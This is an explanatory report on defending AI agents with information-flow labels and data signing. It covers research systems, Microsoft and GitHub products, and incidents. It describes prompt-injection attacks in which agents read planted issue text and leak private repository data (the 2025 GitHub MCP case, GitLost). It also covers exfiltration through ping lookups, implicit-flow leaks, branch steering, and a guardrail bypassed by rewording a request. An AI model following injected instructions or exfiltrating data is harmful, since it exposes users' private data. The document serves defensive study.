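Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that task completion is an unfair measure of label checks and similar defences. These defences reduce task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, but the comparison is with an undefended agent that never asks permission, whereas real products often ask a person before consequential actions. The team therefore counted how many approvals an agent needs. Basic label checks cut that number by up to a factor of 1.5 without reducing task completion, because the agent needed approval only for actions whose labels broke a policy.

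The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they appear. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels were correct by construction. They also reviewed the attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successful and dismissed some of them, including ones that altered a text without changing the agent's actions or leaking data. AgentDojo is also dated, and Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) left it out of their tests in *APPA* because its attacks no longer succeed against leading models, even without a defence.

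*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies label checks to agents that use a web browser. To keep the results from depending on how easily a model is fooled, the researchers let the attacker choose the model's output whenever the model had read untrusted text. SPIDES still blocked all 56 attacks with each of five models, and completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the harmless tasks. However, the researchers built the 28 test websites themselves and gave every element a correct label.

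### The premises of the guarantee

Unlike training, information-flow control can guarantee that, whatever the model does, untrusted text will not determine a consequential action and private data will not reach anyone without permission to read it. This guarantee holds only if the labels are right when data enters, the software tracks every flow, every sink has a policy, and every endorsement is sound.

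#### Labels at entry

Labelling data by website cannot separate a shop's own prices from strangers' reviews or the customer's saved card when all three appear on the same page. SOPGuard, a defence that tracks only which site data came from, would not stop an agent from posting private account details in a public comment on the same site. In the SPIDES tests, between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard.

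SPIDES instead relies on site operators to label the parts of their pages, since only they know which parts outsiders can write. On a site that the user trusts, any element without a label counts as trusted and public, so if the operator forgets to label the reviews, SPIDES treats them all as trusted. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that the opposite default, treating unlabelled data as untrusted, leads to silent over-blocking. APPA gives unlabelled data a third label, "unknown", and lets the agent keep working until a sensitive action depends on that data. A registered program must then determine the proper label, or the software refuses the action.

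Even a careful rule can produce a wrong label. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, but someone may have shared it more widely. They also mention that a system could upgrade a document to trusted after a prompt-injection detector clears it. The guarantee for that document would then be no stronger than the detector.

#### Flows that leave no label

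CaMeL's interpreter labels a variable when a program changes it under the influence of a secret. But a program can also reveal a secret by leaving a variable unchanged, a problem that computer scientists described in the 1970s. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found this problem in CaMeL and explain it in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*. The following version starts with two public variables, A and B, both set to true, and a secret bank balance.

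| Instruction | If the balance is above £10,000 | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| If the balance is above £10,000, set A to false | A becomes false and secret | A stays true and public |
| If A is true, set B to false | Skipped, so B stays true and public | B becomes false and public |
| If B is true, send an email | The email goes out | No email |

Anyone who receives the email learns that the balance is above £10,000, even though B was public throughout. The interpreter did not label B because the instruction that would have changed B did not run.

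Garby and colleagues found another leak outside the interpreter. When a program fails, an ordinary Python loop has the privileged model write a new one and starts again with clean labels. Whether a policy blocked the program can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Twenty attempts could identify one value among about a million. CaMeL censors the error messages passed between attempts, but with no formal guarantee.

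Neither leak would be easy for an outsider to exploit, because the privileged model writes the program from the user's request and the outsider would first have to influence that program. But CaMeL's protection of secrets still depends partly on the privileged model writing programs that don't cause these leaks.

To close such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language in which every value has a label and conversations with a model are part of the language. They proved a property called *noninterference*, which says roughly that changing the secrets does not change what an outside observer sees. Because a model's output is random, the proof compares probabilities. If $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the distributions of public outputs for two different secrets, then

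$$\Delta(\mu,\nu)\le\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{div}(\mu)+\mathrm{div}(\nu)\big)$$

where $\Delta$ measures how far apart the distributions are and $\mathrm{div}$ is the probability that the program never finishes. If the program always finishes, the distributions are identical. The proof covers every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

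The guarantee makes agents harder to build. A retry loop has to run inside the language, so an attempt that reads untrusted data makes the next attempt untrusted too. The team's agent, Randori, avoids this by first testing its program on simulated tools, whose responses it can safely trust, and using the real ones only when the program works.

By design, FIDES does not prevent this kind of leak. Its guarantee covers data that the agent copies or passes on, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something from its choices. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing such leaks would require forbidding almost every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything secret.

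An agent's choices can reveal private information even when it writes none of it. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) describe an outsider who asks an agent to clean up a shared page that mixes real and invented facts about someone. The agent refuses to delete the real facts, which shows the outsider which ones they are. On live Gmail and Notion accounts, this method extracted 34.7% of the protected items from an agent that used a model to check for privacy violations.

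#### Sinks without a policy

A policy cannot control an action that nobody recognised as a sink. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how Claude Code asked for approval before many commands that could send data out, but not before "ping", which tests whether another computer is reachable. Ping looks up the address it receives. An agent under an attacker's influence could put a stolen key in that address, and the lookup request would carry the key to the attacker's server.

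Some tools have no fixed effect that a policy can describe. A click in a browser may open a link or delete an account, depending on the page. SPIDES treats every click, navigation or form submission directed at a trusted site as consequential, because the user may be logged in there.

The timing of the check matters when one tool both reads and sends data. Kravchenko and colleagues tested a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single call. If the software checks only the labels already in the context, it finds nothing secret, because the ledger hasn't been read yet, and allows the call. APPA avoids this by adding the labels of the data the tool will read before checking the recipient.

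A policy also has to cover what the receiving program does with the data. Santos-Grueiro (2026) points out in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* that a code change or database command may look like harmless text in a tool request, but it changes how the receiving system behaves. The policy also has to cover repetition, since outside text should not decide how often a payment runs.

#### Endorsements

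Many useful tasks need some untrusted data to become trusted. Garby and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send $50. The payment tool needs trusted details, and the only source is a web page.

One approach is to endorse only answers in a narrow format. If a quarantined model must choose one of $n$ fixed tags for an email, the sender can convey at most $\log_2 n$ bits. That makes it hard to pass along an instruction, but it does not limit the harm a single bit can do. If the refund agent asks only whether a customer is entitled to a refund, a fraudulent customer can get the money by making the quarantined model answer yes.

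Another approach is to ask the user. Prudentia, an agent built by Kolluri and colleagues, can ask the user to endorse a whole text instead of approving each action. For an email with ten to-do items, this replaces ten approvals with one. On AgentDojo, Prudentia reduced the number of approvals by up to a factor of 1.9. But a user who endorses the email for the sake of nine routine items also endorses the tenth, even if it is malicious.

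Santos-Grueiro proposes narrower permissions, each valid for one field of one kind of request. For example, a build log may supply the path of the file to repair, once a program has checked that the path is valid, but it cannot fill in the field that records a manager's approval of the change.

Sometimes only a model can judge whether a release is safe. FlowSeal, a defence Shim and colleagues built, runs its checks outside the agent's conversation, where an outsider cannot persuade the agent to skip them. But a separate model still decides whether an outgoing text reveals a protected record. FlowSeal limited leaks to between 0% and 3.3% of protected items across the team's tests and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks. These are good results, but because this step relies on a model's judgement, they don't guarantee that it will stop every leak.

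Randori may write endorsements into its program, but only before it reads any outside data. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it completed 75% of unattacked runs with GPT-5.2, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs across three models. CaMeL completes about as many of these tasks with its policy checks off, and half as many with them on. The two successful attacks do not contradict the Lean proof, because when a program endorses data, the proof still guarantees that secrets are protected, but not that the endorsed data is free of an outsider's influence.

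### False facts on a permitted path

Even when all four premises hold, a false claim can do harm without triggering a forbidden action. FIDES does not treat a reply to the user as a consequential action. The shopping assistant that repeats the false ten-year kettle guarantee would pass every check, because it only reads a page and answers a question.

The same is true of a summary. Costa et al. note that an email can make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the planner then sends to a colleague as instructed. A stricter policy could require the summary to be trusted, but then the agent could never send a summary of an outsider's email. If the software shows the label to the colleague, they would at least know that text from outsiders shaped the summary.

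Agents that operate a computer through its screen face a more dangerous version. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a planner that writes a complete plan in advance, with branches for what the screen might show. A separate model looks at the screen and identifies which case applies. An attacker can add a fake button to make this model misidentify the case, so the agent takes a harmful branch that the planner wrote for a different situation. The paper calls this attack *branch steering*, and it works without adding any steps to the plan.

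### Label creep

Labels can only become more restrictive as an agent works, unless someone endorses or declassifies the data. After a long enough session, nearly everything may be labeled untrusted and readable by almost nobody, so the software blocks most useful actions. This problem, called *label creep*, follows from the rule in Biba's looser policy that a program's level falls to that of the least trusted data it has read.

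One remedy is to divide the work among several agents, so that an untrusted document affects only the agent that reads it. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They generated thousands of random tasks, each a set of tool calls that depend on one another, and marked some calls as sources of sensitive data. Their measure of lost usefulness was

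$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\text{tool calls that introduce or run under the restrictive label}}{\text{all tool calls}}$$

No language model took part, so the results describe how labels spread and not how well real agents work.

Agents that could pass data directly to one another kept labels contained best. When every message went through a central coordinator, the coordinator picked up the restrictive label and spread it. With four sensitive calls out of 20, this arrangement lost about five percentage points more usefulness than the best possible arrangement. Adding agents reduced the loss, as did giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents. But more agents can mean many more links to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. Even the best possible arrangement lost some usefulness, because a tool call that depends on sensitive data inherits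 that data's label however the agents are connected.

Another remedy is to drop labels from data that did not affect the output. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs flowed into each tool call and keeps only their labels. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, this removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels but missed necessary ones in 3.9% of episodes. A policy like that of FIDES blocked all 34 attack calls in the test. Still, unlike a rule that never drops a necessary label, this method occasionally does, and an attacker would look for text whose label it drops. An earlier method finds the messages that seem to matter and has the model write its answer again from those alone. That is safer because the new answer cannot contain anything from the messages left out, although they may have affected which ones the software kept.

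APPA isolates untrusted text in a temporary branch of the conversation. When the agent needs to read an outside page, the software copies the conversation and its labels into the branch. The agent reads the page there, so only the branch becomes untrusted. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a support agent that reads a public issue this way and gets back only a ticket number, a severity and a component name. The software checks that these fit the agreed format and discards the branch. A compromised branch can still return a false severity, so the deployer has to decide whether to treat such answers as trusted.

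In simulated office work with GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of tasks with the branches and 56.5% without them. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 guarded runs across all its tests. Those runs repeated 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 different tasks would be. The FIDES configurations did much worse in the same tests, but Kravchenko and colleagues had set them up themselves, with policies that left out many of the restrictions the office tasks tested.

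### Tasks that depend on the untrusted text

CaMeL's plan is safe because the privileged model writes it before reading anything from outside, but some tasks cannot be planned that way. Costa and colleagues define the difference precisely. Let $D$ be the set of possible contents of the user's files and messages, and let $A(d)$ be the set of action sequences that would complete the task if the contents were $d$. The agent can plan in advance only if

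$$\bigcap_{d\in D}A(d)\neq\varnothing$$

so that at least one sequence works whatever the messages contain. "Summarise my last three emails and send the summary to Priya" passes this test, because the steps are always the same. "Do whatever is on today's to-do list" fails it.

By this definition, 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks depend on the data, compared with 43.8% of its banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES correctly blocks most of these, because the policy forbids payments ordered by an untrusted file. In one task, the agent had to change the user's password if it saw a suspicious transaction. It passed the checks by judging only the amount, without opening the description, so it finished the task with less evidence than a person would want.

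Planning one step at a time lets the agent adapt to what it finds. Zhou and colleagues built a language-based system in which a program can look at a search result and then call the agent again to decide what to do next. The new call is at least as restricted as the old one. They report that the system completes more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL does. The developer's policy still has to specify in advance what untrusted findings may lead to.

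Computer-use tasks are hard to plan in advance because nobody can list everything that might appear on the screen. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) treats recovery from unexpected states as an open problem. A planner that reads the screen to find out what went wrong is exposed to anything an attacker has put there, but without the screen it has to guess. The paper suggests training planners specifically for computer use so that they anticipate more of the possible states.

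Better prediction will not help with the to-do list, because the outside text is itself the instruction. Someone authorized to instruct the agent has to decide whether the list's author may also instruct it, and for which kinds of action.

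## Information-flow control in products

Since early 2026, Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub have built parts of information-flow control into developer tools. Most of this is experimental or off by default. The main exception is GitHub Agentic Workflows, which restricted what could influence its agents but not where private data could go. In July 2026, a security company showed how to make it leak a private file.

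### What has shipped

Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, on 20 May 2026. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026) introduces it as an experimental feature that developers have to switch on. Developers then label the tools that return outside text and mark the tools that must not run once the agent has read such text. According to Microsoft's later documentation, FIDES works only for agents written in Python, and a version for the company's .NET platform is coming.

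GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, has similar checks behind a feature flag, a setting that turns on unfinished features. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* explains that the agent keeps one label for its whole context, updates it after each tool result, and checks it before using certain tools from the GitHub MCP server. The checks don't yet cover all of that server's tools or any other server.

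Agents use the GitHub MCP server to read repositories and post to them. The server can attach labels to its results if a developer requests it, but it does not enforce them. According to pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the reference page for the label code, enforcement happens in "a separate service", so the labels have no effect on an agent whose software ignores them.

Agentic Workflows is further along. It turns a maintainer's plain-language description of a task into a GitHub Actions workflow that runs an agent. GitHub (2026) announced a public preview on 11 June, and a later notice in GitHub's *Secret scanning on demand for developers and agents* lists the product as generally available. The product's *integrity filtering* ranks content by the author's relationship to the project and by whether a maintainer has accepted it, then removes anything below a chosen level from the agent's search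 results. This is close to Biba's strict policy, whereas FIDES follows the looser one.

| Product | What it does with labels | Status | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Framework | Checks them before consequential actions | Experimental | No |
| Copilot CLI | Checks them before some GitHub actions | Experimental | No |
| GitHub MCP server | Attaches them to results | Optional | No |
| Agentic Workflows | Hides low-integrity content from the agent | Generally available | For public repositories |

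Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to offer anything equivalent in a product. Google DeepMind published CaMeL as research, and OpenAI's Lockdown Mode restricts network requests but doesn't label data. Microsoft and GitHub don't seem to have published adoption figures for their features.

### How a default label promotes a stranger's text

The May release of FIDES treated unlabeled tools as trusted and public. Suppose a support agent has one tool that fetches tickets and another that changes files. The developer bars the file tool from running in untrusted contexts but forgets to label the ticket tool. A customer's ticket then enters the context as trusted, so the check, though working correctly, lets the file tool run even if the change follows instructions in the ticket.

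Microsoft asked developers whether it should adopt a stricter default, and its later documentation describes one. Output from an unlabelled tool now counts as untrusted, so the same ticket would block the file tool. According to the documentation, a tool the developer forgot to label "fails closed". That is true for limiting the influence of untrusted content, but the default doesn't keep private data secret, because unlabelled output still counts as public. If the developer forgets to label a tool that returns salary records, the agent may post those records anywhere.

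The same documentation describes a fallback in which an unlabelled tool's result takes the combined label of its inputs. This suits a tool that summarises text passed to it, but the ticket tool's only input is a ticket number. If an employee typed the number, the fallback would make the customer's text trusted again. The documentation doesn't make clear which of the two rules takes priority. Microsoft suggests a more cautious approach for unlabelled MCP tools, treating results from any tool that reaches outside sources as untrusted and results from any tool that requires a login as private. The ticket would then be labelled untrusted and the salaries private.

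#### Private repositories

The GitHub MCP server labels files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and public, and those from private repositories as trusted and private. The trusted label makes sense because strangers can't post in a private repository, but their text can still get there if an employee pastes it or software copies it in.

Suppose a customer emails an error report, and the company's help-desk software turns it into an issue in a private repository, much as Zendesk emails became Jira issues. The GitHub server labels the issue trusted and private. Microsoft describes a policy that stops an agent from posting publicly when its context is both untrusted and private. Because the issue is labeled trusted, the policy as described would not stop the agent from following instructions in the email and publishing the company's code.

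Microsoft's sample code for the Agent Framework handles this case better. It labels every issue untrusted, including those in private repositories, because the developer does not control who writes them. The drawback is that it treats a colleague's issue the same as a stranger's.

Agentic Workflows uses finer levels, which GitHub sets out in its guide to integrity filtering:

| Level | What GitHub places there | How a stranger's text can get there |
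|---|---|---|
| Merged | Everything merged into the main branch, whoever wrote it | A maintainer merges a fix that includes an unchecked comment |
| Approved | Posts by owners, members and collaborators, everything in private repositories, and posts by trusted bots | Software copies a customer's email into a private issue |
| Unapproved | Posts by outside contributors, including first-time ones | The contributor posts it |
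| None | Posts by people with no previous connection to the project | Anyone with an account posts it |

In public repositories, the agent sees only content at the top two levels unless the maintainers choose otherwise. Private repositories have no default minimum level. The built-in list of trusted bots includes Copilot, so if an outsider's issue leads Copilot to propose a code change, the proposal may rank above the issue that prompted it.

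Maintainers can also raise a particular issue to "approved" by giving it a designated GitHub label or, with an optional feature, a thumbs-up. This is endorsement in the full sense, and it leaves a record. However, the published rules depend on whether the issue has the label and don't mention later edits to its text. An author may therefore be able to get a harmless issue approved and then rewrite it. Anthropic addressed this problem in its code action by ignoring later edits.

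### The 2025 attack on the GitHub MCP server

Microsoft illustrates its labels with an attack that the security company Invariant Labs published in May 2025. An outsider opens an issue in a public repository and includes instructions for the owner's agent. The agent, which can also access the owner's private repositories through the GitHub MCP server, reads the issue and follows the instructions to fetch private data and publish it where the outsider can read it. BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* (2025) reports that Invariant found the weakness with automated scanners that look for ways to manipulate agents.

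GitHub first added narrower protections. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began blocking calls to its hosted MCP server that would expose recognisable secrets, such as passwords, in public repositories. This does not protect private source code or business plans that contain no such secrets. In December, GitHub (2025) introduced a lockdown mode that restricts content from untrusted contributors in public repositories.

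Labels deal with the combination of sources:

| Step | Label of the agent's context | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the public issue | Untrusted and public | Allowed |
| Read a file in the private repository | Untrusted and private | Allowed |
| Post a comment on the public issue | Untrusted and private | Blocked |

The rule blocks the comment even if the model is completely fooled. An agent that works only in public repositories, or only in private ones, can finish without interruption. But the rule would also block an honest reply to a public bug report if the agent had consulted private code to write it, and a person would then have to approve it.

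### GitLost

*GitLost* (Levi, 6 July 2026) describes how Noma Security, the company behind ForcedLeak, produced almost the same leak in Agentic Workflows. Noma's test workflow ran whenever someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and text, could post a comment, and had read access to other repositories in the organisation, including private ones. The researchers wrote an issue that looked like a sales executive's follow-up to a customer meeting. They included a question about a file in a private repository alongside routine questions, and the agent answered them all in a public comment.

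mcp.directory's *GitLost* reports that the leaked file was a two-line description of a test project, but the agent could have posted anything its access token allowed it to read. Levi got past GitHub's guardrails against such leaks by trying different wordings until adding one ordinary connecting word made the model answer instead of refusing.

#### Which rules were active

Microsoft's statement that Agentic Workflows "makes similar choices" to the GitHub MCP server in enforcing information-flow control was only partly true. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, by GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, states that the product tracked the secrecy of data from private repositories but did not yet enforce limits on where that data went. It warns that integrity filtering therefore cannot prevent leaks between repositories.

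The part of the system that accepts the agent's comments has a list of the secrecy labels it will accept. In the test workflow's published settings, that list contained only an asterisk, which means any label. mcp.directory concludes that nothing checked whether a comment contained another repository's contents, although the software had a place for such a check.

The asterisk was also the default setting, because workflows could read all repositories unless they were configured otherwise. GitHub's documentation from April says that a workflow with this scope gets an output channel that accepts every label, while a workflow limited to a named repository gets a channel that accepts only that repository's label. The software therefore placed fewer restrictions on what an agent could publish when the agent could reach more private data.

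The integrity filter's role is less clear. By default, it should have hidden a stranger's issue from an agent working in a public repository. If the researchers posted the issue from an account that belonged to the test project, the filter would have treated it as approved and let it through. If they used an outside account, the filter should have removed the issue from anything the agent fetched through its GitHub tools, but not from text the workflow had already copied into the prompt. The published settings don't show which happened, because the software fills in the minimum integrity level when the workflow runs. The demonstration therefore proves that private data could leak, but it is weaker evidence that any stranger could have triggered the leak under the default settings.

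#### Whose mistake it was

Several developers objected that the researchers had caused the leak themselves. GitHub explains that these workflows can read only their own repository and public ones by default, and that access to other private repositories requires an extra credential. The researchers had supplied that credential. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes the leak to an over-permissioned workflow and "a guardrail that could be talked around".

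The objection is fair about the credential. A narrower one would have prevented the leak, and nobody has shown how many real organisations use such a broad one. But being allowed to read a file doesn't make it safe to publish. An agent may need to read a private library to answer a question about the public program that uses it, and confidentiality labels are meant to allow this without exposing the library. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), its March account of the product's security design, had already warned that a manipulated agent could hide secrets in public issues and comments. The firewall it describes could not stop this leak, because the workflow was supposed to post comments.

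#### GitHub's response

According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub did not answer The Register's request for comment and had not added Noma's proposed warning to its documentation. However, GitHub changed its software at about the same time. The 12 July version of *MCP Gateway*, GitHub's guide to the program that stands between these agents and their tools, describes two default protections that were not in the 25 June version. If a workflow runs in a public repository, its agent can read only public repositories, whatever its credential allows. The gateway also checks whether the place the agent is writing to is public.

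The first of these protections would have stopped the demonstration before the agent read the private file. The dates suggest that GitHub was responding to GitLost, but it may have planned the change earlier, especially as Noma had reported the flaw before publishing. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a code change merged on 12 July, doesn't mention the incident. It lets maintainers exempt individual tool servers from the second protection. They can also switch off both protections with one setting, unless the workflow uses a strict mode that forbids this.

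### Wrong rules and rules that did not run

In GitLost, the gateway applied its output rule, but the rule was wrong. Microsoft 365 Copilot had a different fault earlier that year. Companies can attach sensitivity labels to emails and set policies that stop Copilot from processing the confidential ones. *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* (Freestone, 2026) describes a coding error that caused Copilot Chat to ignore correct labels and policies, and to read and summarise confidential emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders.

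Customers reported the fault on 21 January 2026. Microsoft began releasing a fix in early February and had not finished by the middle of the month. It did not disclose how many organisations were affected, though Britain's National Health Service had flagged the problem internally. Microsoft said users had seen only information they were already allowed to see, which limits the harm. But the companies had set a rule about what Copilot could process, separate from the permissions that controlled what users could open.

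GitHub had a smaller fault of the same kind. Its *Weekly Update* (2026) for 18 March announced the automatic minimum level for public repositories. The *Weekly Update* (2026) for 23 March reported that workflows using a GitHub App to log in had been exempt, and that a new release fixed this.

| Case | The rule | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES in May 2026 | Output from an unlabelled tool is trusted | Applied a wrong rule |
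| GitHub's labels for private repositories | Everything in a private repository is trusted | Applies a rule that is wrong for copied outside text |
| GitLost | Comments may contain data with any secrecy label | Applied a wrong rule |
| GitHub App logins | Agents in public repositories see only approved content | Skipped a sound rule |
| Copilot | Leave confidential emails out | Skipped a sound rule |

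Skipped rules and wrong rules need different tests. A company can find a skipped rule by putting a labelled test email in every folder and checking whether Copilot uses any of them. That test would not reveal a wrong rule, because the software would be following its settings. To find a wrong rule, somebody has to work out who could have written each piece of data and who could read each output, then compare the answers with the labels.

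Freestone argues that companies should enforce such rules in a separate system, so that one bug can't disable both the AI product and its controls. He is an executive at Kiteworks, which sells such a system. A separate check could have caught the Copilot fault if the emails had passed through it. It might not have prevented GitLost, where the gateway already ran separately from the agent but was set to let everything out.

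### What nobody has measured

The benchmark results for FIDES and similar systems come from simulated tasks. There seem to be no published figures on how these controls perform in everyday use, not even on how many real attacks they have blocked.

The products collect some of the data needed to calculate a false-alarm rate. The Agent Framework logs blocked actions and has a trial mode that tracks labels without blocking anything. Microsoft advises developers to start enforcement once the false-alarm rate is acceptable, but gives no typical rate. GitHub logs every item that its filter hides, with the author and the reason. But the reason given is only that the item's integrity was too low, whether the item was a hostile issue or an honest bug report from a newcomer. Someone would have to read a sample of the hidden items to estimate how many were attacks.

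Microsoft writes that routine human approval "erodes vigilance", and its labels are meant to limit approval requests to cases that matter. In the Agent Framework, a request shows the tool and the label that caused the block, but Microsoft acknowledges that users can't see the full reasoning behind it. A useful study would measure how many requests people receive in a day, how many they approve, and how often they approve a planted test attack. It would also count the tasks that people abandon or finish by hand after a block.

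Sorting new bug reports is one of the main uses GitHub suggests for Agentic Workflows, but the default filter hides reports from outsiders. The next, less strict level also excludes people with no previous connection to the project, who may write many of the reports. To have the agent sort those people's reports, a maintainer must either approve each one first or lower the minimum to "none" and rely on the other protections. Public projects keep their workflow settings in files that anyone can read, so outside researchers could estimate how often maintainers lower the minimum.

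## Data signing: what a signature proves

GitHub can rank an issue by its author because it records which account posted each issue. A company that receives the same text as a file or an email can't consult that record. A digital signature is sent with the data, so any recipient can check who signed the data without trusting whoever delivered it.

### From a hash to a signature

Signing starts with a *hash*. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a fixed-length number, in this case 256 bits. The same bytes always produce the same hash, and changing one letter produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can stand in for the file.

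Anyone can compute a hash, so it doesn't identify an author. A signer therefore has two linked keys, a private one to keep secret and a public one to hand out. To sign a message $m$, the signer's software computes

$$h=H(m)\qquad\qquad \sigma=\text{Sign}(k_{private},h)$$

and sends the signature $\sigma$ along with the message. The recipient's software hashes the message it received, $m'$, and runs

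$$\text{Verify}(k_{public},H(m'),\sigma)$$

The check succeeds only if $m'$ has the same hash as the original and the matching private key produced $\sigma$. The recipient also has to know whose key it is, and usually learns this from a *certificate*, which links the key to a name and is issued by an organisation the recipient already trusts.

If a manufacturer signs a page that promises a ten-year guarantee on its kettle, the signature proves that the holder of the manufacturer's key signed those exact bytes. The signature would still be valid if the guarantee were invented.

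### "Signed, therefore safe to use as context"

A system that lets signed text influence an agent relies on a chain of premises, and the signature check establishes only the first.

| Premise | What can support it | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| This key signed these exact bytes | The signature check | None, if the cryptography and the software are sound |
| The key belongs to the named party | A certificate | The certificate names a lookalike domain |
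| Nobody else used the key | Secure storage, and cancelling lost keys | A thief signs with a stolen key |
| The signer still means the text, for this reader and purpose | A signed expiry date, recipient and purpose | Someone resends last year's price list |
| The signer vouches for all of it | Separate marking of quoted text | A supplier's signed email quotes a stranger |
| The signer is right, and may direct this action | A separate check of the facts and the signer's rights | A verified customer's ticket asks for another customer's file |

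The signature on the customer's ticket, like any verified name, only tells the system whose rights to look up.

A stolen key is harder to deal with, because the thief's signatures are mathematically identical to the owner's. The owner can announce that the key is no longer valid, but this protects only recipients who check for such announcements. Recipients also need a reliable record of when each text was signed, or they must reject everything the owner signed before the theft.

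A signature check doesn't test whether data is current, so the old price list will verify for as long as the recipient accepts the public key. A signer can include an expiry date or a version number in the signed bytes so that the recipient's software can reject an outdated copy. For a payment order, the signer would also include a unique number so that nobody could submit the same order twice.

The signature on the supplier's email covers the stranger's paragraph as well as the supplier's own. The supplier may have quoted that paragraph only to ask whether it was true.

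### What email authentication achieved

Email has used signatures of this kind for almost two decades. Under a standard called DKIM, the sender's mail server signs the body of a message and some of its headers, and the receiving server looks up the public key in the sending domain's public records. Gmail and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail since February 2024.

Spammers pass these checks too. They can buy a domain, publish a key for it and sign every message, and the signature then correctly shows that the mail came from their domain. Authentication is still worthwhile because it makes it hard to send mail in a bank's name and lets mail providers build up a reputation for each domain. Reputation takes time to build, so a newly registered domain has none.

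In April 2025 the software developer Nick Johnson described a phishing email that Google had signed. The attacker had registered an app with Google and used the phishing message as the app's name. Google then sent the attacker an automatic security alert containing that name, and the attacker forwarded the alert to victims. DKIM doesn't tie a message to the mailbox that receives it, so the forwarded copy still passed the DKIM check. The attack combined a replay with a signed message that quoted a stranger. An assistant that trusted whatever Google signed would have mistaken the attacker's words for Google's.

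### Hashes for datasets and indexed pages

A search system can store a page's hash when it indexes the page, then fetch the page again and compare hashes before relying on it. This detects whether the page has changed since indexing, for example because somebody bought the expired domain, but it also rejects pages where only the date or an advertisement has changed. Hashing only the article text would reduce these false alarms, but the software would have to decide which parts of the page are the article.

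A hash can't help if the first copy was bad. If the crawler saved a Wikipedia article three minutes after someone vandalised it, the vandalised version will match the stored hash and the corrected one won't. Signing the list of hashes prevents an attacker from passing the check by replacing both a file and its listed hash.

Six of the ten image datasets in the expired-domain study now publish hashes, but there seems to be no similar count for text datasets. Common Crawl's index includes a hash for every page it captures, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face displays SHA-256 hashes for large files. These hashes let users detect an altered copy. But Common Crawl computes its hash from whatever the crawler found, including any hostile comment on the page.

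### Signed software packages

Package registries are a good test of signing because millions of developers install from them and attackers try hard to compromise them. On npm and PyPI, the main registries for JavaScript and Python, a project can publish a package with an *attestation*, a signed statement of which repository and workflow produced it. npm introduced attestations in 2023 and PyPI in 2024, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026).

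Both use Sigstore, a free signing service, so developers don't have to guard a key for years. The build job proves its identity to Sigstore with a token from GitHub or a similar platform. Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, for a new key. The job then signs the package, and a public log records the event. *Trusted publishing* uses the same kind of identity instead of a password to upload the package.

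PyPI's history shows why someone has to check signatures. It used to accept signatures made with PGP, an older system in which developers manage their own keys. When PyPI (2024) reviewed these signatures, it found many that neither it nor its users could verify. It now checks each attestation on upload and rejects any that fail.

Adoption figures depend on whether one counts packages or uploads. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) found attestations on 2.0% to 6.6% of packages across four registries. PyPI (2025) reported them on 17% of the year's uploads, a measure that gives more weight to projects that publish often.

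#### The unauthorised Cline release

Cline 2.3.0, the release that installed OpenClaw on developers' machines, had a signature but no attestation, according to npm records reproduced in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026). npm signs the packages it distributes, so whoever used the stolen token to publish the release got a signature automatically. A nightly version from the same day has both a signature and an attestation, and its records name GitHub's build service as the publisher instead of a user account.

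Accounts differ on when Cline began using attestations. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, writes that all earlier legitimate releases came through trusted publishing. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) places the switch after the incident. The nightly's version number ends in what appears to be a timestamp for 12:17 UTC on 17 February, 51 minutes after the unauthorised release and seven hours before the clean one. Trusted publishing was therefore probably already working for nightly versions, but Cline still allowed the older method, token publishing. Plate draws the same conclusion from the records, and notes that npm advises projects to restrict token publishing once they have set up trusted publishing.

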